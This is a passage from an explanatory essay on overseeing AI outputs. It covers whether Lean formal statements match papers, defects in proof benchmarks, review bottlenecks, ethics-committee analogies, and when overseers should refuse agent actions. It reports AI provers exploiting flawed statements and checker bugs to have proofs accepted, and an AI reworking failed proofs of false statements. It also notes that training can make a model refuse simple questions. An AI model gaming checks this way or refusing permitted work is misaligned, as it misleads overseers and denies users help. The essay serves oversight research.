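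Comparing that file with the paper takes some mathematical knowledge. Maier points out that the paper's main theorem covers programs that use division, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An expert would know that this difference is minor for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. A reader who didn't know this might worry that division makes a faster method possible. However, the formal proof doesn't cover the paper's exact minimum number of operations. Lean can't detect such differences because it doesn't compare the formal statement with the paper.

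Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are common enough to need checking. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. Their software found and proved 398 defects, including false statements and statements whose conditions contradicted each other. A theorem about objects that meet contradictory conditions is worthless because no such objects exist, which makes it automatically true. Other errors come from Lean's conventions, such as evaluating 2 − 3 as 0 when working with whole numbers that can't be negative. An AI system that earns reward for accepted proofs has an incentive to exploit these flaws, as well as bugs in the checker. At least three proofs attributed to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of a bug in older versions of Lean.

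People who check formal statements need to know both Lean and the subject. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind and others maintain. Contributors have corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics, and human reviewers with both kinds of knowledge must now approve every addition. AI systems help by trying to prove and disprove the statements, since an unexpectedly easy result often reveals a mistake. But *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which three false statements survived several rounds of an AI's own review. The AI kept restructuring its failed proofs until a person found counterexamples. The researchers recommend that people review every statement before an AI tries to prove it.

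This review can itself become a bottleneck. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day in October 2026, and about 156 of them (42%) came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A reader of the formal statement is like a patient who knows what operation they are agreeing to but not how the anaesthetic works. That is enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to build on the proof or find out what else it contains. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that when AI produced another major result, about the six-dimensional sphere, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said a formal proof had given people confidence in the statement, but the effort to digest the original argument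 had "just begun". *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians spotted that OpenAI's matrix paper also settled a question from the 1970s, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. An unnoticed function in a program may be less welcome than an unnoticed theorem. A formal proof that a program sorts a list correctly wouldn't rule out that it also copies the list to someone else's server, unless the statement covered that too.

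### Relying on other protections

In medical research, ethics committees (review boards in the US) and surrogates protect people who don't fully understand a study, by understanding what the participant doesn't. US federal rules require a review board to have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution, and bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest.

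Surrogate decision-making is a poor model for handling an output that nobody understands. Surrogates ideally decide as the patient would have wanted, but whether a drug schedule is safe doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. If the surrogate is someone who knows more, such as a pharmacist, the operator is again sending the output to an expert.

An ethics committee is a more useful model because it can limit harm in advance without seeing every later event. Someone in a similar role for AI could decide which topics a model may discuss and which tools an agent may use, and could limit the damage a mistake could do. For a coding agent, they might require backups, an automated check of its commands and a trial release to a few users. Such limits work only where harm would be small and reversible. They don't help with the drug schedule, because a user who follows it may be hurt before anyone can withdraw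 it.

It is often unclear who has this role. A developer's own safety staff may understand the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outside testers are more independent but may see only a sample of outputs and have no power to delay a release. Users are the last to see an answer and usually know least about its faults. Each group may also rely on another. In Google's case, a rater could assume that other evaluations would catch a medical error, and the people running those evaluations could assume that the raters had checked for it.

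The operator should name the person responsible, confirm that this person can stop the output, and test the protection by planting faults that raters are known to miss.

### Leaving the output out or refusing the action

If none of these options works, the operator can leave the output out of the training data, and an overseer can refuse the action. The biobank panel was reluctant to exclude people, which suggests making both the default before anyone is under pressure to approve a particular case.

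Leaving out the drug schedule avoids rewarding a dangerous answer, but it doesn't teach the model to stop giving such answers. Users will still ask about their prescriptions, and the model will respond based on what it learned elsewhere. The operator could instead add comparisons in which the better answer explains the uncertainty and refers the user to a pharmacist. Raters can recognise a clear referral without knowing whether the schedule is safe. If such examples are too common, though, the model may refuse simple questions, such as the usual dose of paracetamol. The developer should test for this and could block the topic in the released product until experts can evaluate the model's answers.

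Excluding difficult outputs can also make an evaluation misleading. If experts can't settle 200 of a model's 1,000 answers and 760 of the other 800 are correct, the model's accuracy is 95% on the settled answers but could be anywhere from 76% to 96% on all 1,000. The operator should report the 200 unsettled answers along with the 95%.

Refusal is the right default for an overseer when waiting would do little harm and a mistake would do a lot. Suppose a command would save an hour if it worked but cause 200 hours of repairs if it failed. Approving it saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. An overseer who doesn't understand the command can't estimate that chance by reading it. A record of similar commands could help, but the overseer would need about 600 without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, and a new kind of command would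 have no such record.

Refusing isn't always safe. If a server is failing or an attacker is already inside the system, delay may do more damage than an imperfect repair. The operator should decide in advance what the agent may do in an emergency, choosing actions that the overseer already understands, such as disconnecting the server or restoring the last backup.
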